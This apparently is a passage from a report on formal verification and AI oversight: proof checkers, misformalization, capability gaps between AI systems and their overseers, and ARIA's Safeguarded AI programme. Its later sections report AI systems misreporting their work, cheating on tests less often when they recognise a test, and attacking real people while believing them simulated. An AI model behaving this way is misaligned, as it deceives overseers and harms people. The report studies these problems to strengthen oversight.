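After the Collatz bug, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and Breitner reports that a public collection now has 36. Running them on the same proofs exposes bugs, because if one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them is wrong. But checkers that share code can share bugs, as when lean4lean copied the kernel bug, so the collection may offer less protection than its size suggests.

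Breitner considers the real solution to be a verified checker, which has its own proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have such proofs, which assume only that ordinary set theory is sound. These proofs also address the worry that the rules of Lean's logic might allow a contradiction. Extra kernels can't settle this, because every kernel that followed the rules correctly would accept the contradiction. An overseer who uses a verified checker still depends on its compiler and hardware, but has little reason to worry about how clever the prover is.

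Better kernels don't protect against misformalization. The main defence is to have someone other than the prover write the statement before the prover starts. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could influence the wording. The comparison tools then confirmed that the proved theorem was the same statement and that the code hadn't redefined any of its terms. Without the check on definitions, a prover could keep the sentence "the frequency stays above 49.2 Hz" and change what "frequency" means.

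The meaning of a theorem statement can change with the library that defines its terms, even if the wording stays the same. The 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof uses a later edition of Mathlib than the original. Artificial Wasteland notes that the two versions state the theorems in identical words but that some of the definitions differ. Sutherland says he hasn't formally checked whether the two are equivalent. Alpöge's release also includes three statements about related functions in its own wording, so readers have to examine those more closely than the one from Mathlib.

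That leaves the definitions for people to read. For the Riemann proof, the statements and the list of axioms come to about 24 lines, though they refer to definitions in Mathlib that many people have used and checked. Other statements need much more code, such as a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, which Buzzard says relies on over 10,000 new lines. If careful review leaves an average of one serious mistake in every 10,000 lines, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.2% for 24 lines, but 43% for the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups. A realistic model of a power grid would probably be closer to the second case, and few people would have used its definitions for anything else.

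Reviewers can test a specification as well as read it. Artificial Wasteland removed the clauses of the Riemann statement one at a time and proved what followed from each change. For example, without the clause that excludes the negative even numbers, −2 becomes a counterexample. Mathematicians can also check that a formal statement has the expected consequences. Maier reports that volunteers combined the Riemann proof with earlier work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

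Engineers could do the same for the grid. They could submit controllers they know are bad and check whether the specification rejects them, or work out how quickly the specification requires a controller to respond. With the mistaken units, the required response time would be 54 minutes, and any grid engineer would see at once that it should be a few seconds. The test needs an overseer who already knows roughly what the answer should be.

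## How the gap has changed as AI systems have grown more capable

As AI systems improve, overseers will know roughly what answer to expect for fewer of the decisions they have to approve. How soon that becomes a problem depends on three gaps:

- The gap in ability between people and the AI system has widened quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On tasks that need judgement, people are often still ahead.
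- The gap between the AI system and the best AI overseer that people have reason to trust jumps whenever a developer releases a stronger system. It shrinks again when people vet a newer overseer.
- The gap between the amount of work AI systems produce and the amount anyone can check has widened wherever a person has to read the work. Formal proofs are an exception, because computers can check them.

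### People and AI systems

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated in September that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate.

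The index compares AI systems with each other, whereas METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares them with people. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent systems can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

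A tenfold longer task doesn't always require the same increase in ability. Fithian (2026) recalculated AI time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For an AI system, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling time for the horizon doesn't show that the gap between people and AI is widening steadily.

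The horizons may also overstate what AI systems can do outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming harder. Timing people on a month-long task requires paying an expert to work on it for a month.

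METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and AI systems did much worse on these. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), is that developers can easily use reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but less easily where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

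Epoch found a similar pattern when it tested AI systems on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the systems tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. The best systems in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The systems did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

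In one failure especially relevant to oversight, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI systems with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the systems' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. An AI system that helped to write a world model could similarly mistake a fault in the records for a fact about the grid.

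*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six recent systems. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude systems analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two lead Epoch's index with about the same score. An overseer who knew only the index would have expected them to be equally good at this work.

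The gap between people and AI varies in both size and direction from task to task. Finding proofs and writing code are among the tasks where AI systems have advanced fastest. Deciding whether a world model leaves out something important looks more like the tasks that people still do better. This helps human overseers for now, but it also means they can't yet rely on AI systems to do this part of the job.

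### AI systems and their AI overseers

Developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of research at the UK AI Security Institute. If the two are equally capable, there is no gap in ability, but the developer has had no more time to establish the overseer's trustworthiness than the system's. An older AI system with a longer record is easier to trust but less capable.

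Even an overseer as capable as the system it checks may judge poorly. Hong found that the AI systems preferred their own output to better work by people. A power company might ask an AI overseer to choose between a world model written by the company's engineers and a worse one from a similar AI system. If the overseer shares the preference Hong found, it may choose the worse model, and a higher score on the index wouldn't necessarily correct that preference.

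The gap in ability depends on how long it takes to vet an overseer and how often the developer replaces it. Suppose the best AI systems gain $r$ points a year, vetting a new overseer takes $L$ years, and the developer installs a new one every $T$ years. An overseer is already $L$ years behind when it starts work, and falls further behind until its replacement arrives, so

$$rL \le \text{gap} \le r(L+T).$$

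If AI systems improve by 14 points a year, vetting an overseer takes three months, and a new overseer is introduced every six months, the gap grows from 3.5 points to 10.5 before each replacement, then drops back to 3.5. Replacing the overseer more often lowers the maximum gap, but only faster vetting lowers the minimum.

This calculation assumes smooth progress, but real progress comes in jumps, when new systems are released. An overseer built on GPT-6 Astra was level with the highest-scoring public system on 8 November and five points behind it the next day, though the overseer had not changed. If the gap grew slowly, the developer could notice the overseer missing a few more faults each month and replace it in time. After a jump, the developer may not notice a problem until the new system has already caused a fault.

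Evidence about the old system can also go out of date overnight. In early November the researcher peralice had reported that AI systems often go on cheating in tests even when it is obvious that they are being tested. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes what happened when the researcher added a line to a task to say that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

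| AI system | Runs with cheating, without the line | Runs with cheating, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The researcher calls the result very tentative because it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work. If the result holds up, an overseer who relied on the earlier finding was wrong from the day of the release.

peralice also came close to accepting false accounts of the system's work. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and after skimming them the researcher suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the system had described its solutions as using different numbers from the ones in its code. Here a simple check of the code was more reliable than a person reading a fluent explanation.

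The effect of a five-point jump depends on the task, as it did in the oversight games described earlier. A system with greater general ability can even be weaker at the task that matters. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in an earlier version of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Fable 5.1 could therefore have been the better of the two at reviewing code.

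The jumps may become larger or more frequent if AI speeds up AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI already speeds up this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If the top score began to rise twice as fast while vetting took as long as before, the gap in the example would range from 7 to 21 points. Nobody knows whether faster research will raise scores in proportion.

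A sound proof checker doesn't need replacing when a stronger AI system arrives, but the world model and the specification need another review. A planner that finds new ways to cut the cost of running a grid may also lower the grid's inertia in ways the previous planner never tried. An unchanged certificate that was safe in practice with last year's planner can therefore fail with this year's.

### Output and the capacity to check it

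In ARIA's 2026 thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology software without help. The testers estimated this would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. A reviewer who carefully reads 200 lines an hour would need two working weeks to read the result.

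Research plans show the same growth. In one exercise for Anthropic, teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the previous system, Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how new an idea was. Experts need time to find errors like these, so a reviewer can't check the plans as fast as the AI system helps write them.

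If a team could read everything its AI agents produced at the start of a year, and their output doubled every four months, it could read only an eighth of it by the end. Hiring can't keep up with growth like that for long. The team could instead have AI systems do the reading, since the computing power that increases output can also be used to check it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But AI review helps only if the reviewers are good at the judgement involved and people have reason to trust them, so the gap between the system and its overseer remains a problem.

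Formal proofs avoid this difficulty. Sutherland recorded that the kernel nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so checking has so far kept up with output for proofs. People still have to read the definitions and the specification, and this reading grows as an organisation verifies more.

Work that is nearly good enough also takes up reviewers' time. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in an output that meets 65% of the criteria. Once an AI system reaches the required standard, people hand over the task. Epoch has already partly automated making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first attempt. If people stop checking at that point, they will miss whatever mistakes remain.

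### Tests that the AI system may recognise

Developers mostly rely on tests to decide whether to trust an AI system as a product or as an overseer. In 96% of runs in an AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying AI system as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards.

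Anthropic has tried to measure how often its systems act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it, by examining their internal states during simulated conversations and tasks. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the system treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier systems were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changed the system's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to correct the test results.

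The correction could be large. Suppose an AI system cheats in 7% of the situations it takes for tests and in 34% of all others, which are the rates that peralice measured for Fable 5.2. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will observe a rate of

$$0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 34\% = 9.7\%.$$

The rate will be 34% for users whose requests never look like tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers' estimate more precise without correcting it.

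An AI system can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The system often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the system's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

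This means an overseer can infer less from good behaviour in a test than before, though bad behaviour still counts against a system. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

A proof about an AI system's code holds whether or not the system recognises a test, so formal guarantees become more attractive as tests become less informative. But overseers also use tests to support the assumptions behind a proof. If an AI planner proposes more cautious schedules when it appears to be in a trial, the trial will make the proof's world model look more accurate than it will be after deployment.

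### The Safeguarded AI programme

In 2025 the Singapore Consensus treated formal guarantees for frontier AI systems as a research goal that developers could not yet meet. The small transformers and narrow conditions in the 2026 verification competition support this view. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, but a proof also needs a specification, and better proof-writing doesn't provide one for a general-purpose chatbot.

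The best-known attempt to provide such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, the £59 million ARIA programme whose gatekeeper design is described earlier in this report. When it began in mid-2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable safety-critical work, such as balancing a power grid, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

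The original plan included paying a dedicated team to develop AI systems with the skills the gatekeeper needed. ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five frontier systems had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now thought many of the skills would soon appear without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its modelling and verification tools.

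ARIA later also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. Its original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep dangerous AI systems off the open market, but ARIA says the pace of progress proved this wrong. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this view, in which an AI system that anyone can download broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

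The change of plan fits the pattern of the three gaps. ARIA had expected to pay for a capable prover, but general progress in AI is producing one. ARIA now funds the overseer's side of the work, which that progress hasn't solved. But moving to cybersecurity also postpones the hardest part of that work. Software is already described precisely by its code, while a description of a power grid or a market has to be built from evidence. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed as a first demonstration would be useful, but it would provide little evidence about whether people can write a trustworthy world model of a grid.

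Ammann's thesis of May 2026 accepts that trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. One branch of the programme is therefore meant to develop tools that help people write and audit them:

- Auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the grid controller, such a tool might show a reviewer that the proof fails if inertia drops to 80 GVA·s, and ask whether that could ever happen.
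- Elicitation tools would help people state what they want and know, including knowledge that is spread among several people or that nobody has written down. A control-room engineer may know about windy nights without ever having thought of them as an assumption.
- Oversight tools would direct reviewers to the decisions that most need their attention and record where each change came from.
- Monitoring tools would compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs.

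If these tools work, a small team of people could audit the output of a much larger group of AI agents. The tools should help most when a reviewer would recognise a problem but hadn't thought to look for it. They would help less when neither the reviewer nor the AI system behind the tool knows about the danger, or when that system leaves it out. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are, and lists as an open question whether frontier systems will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

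Another branch deals with proofs that pass between organisations. A regulator who accepts a company's certificate needs good reason to believe the certificate describes the system the company actually runs. Somebody also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the programme is seeking methods for involving the people who would bear that risk.

The results so far come mostly from the groundwork. A team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses for AI. The interviews show that building a world model outside physics and software can depend heavily on the knowledge of people who do the work, which a better prover wouldn't have extracted. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to build and test these applications. It doesn't report a guarantee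 for any AI system in service, or any test of whether the audit tools help reviewers find a wrong assumption. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
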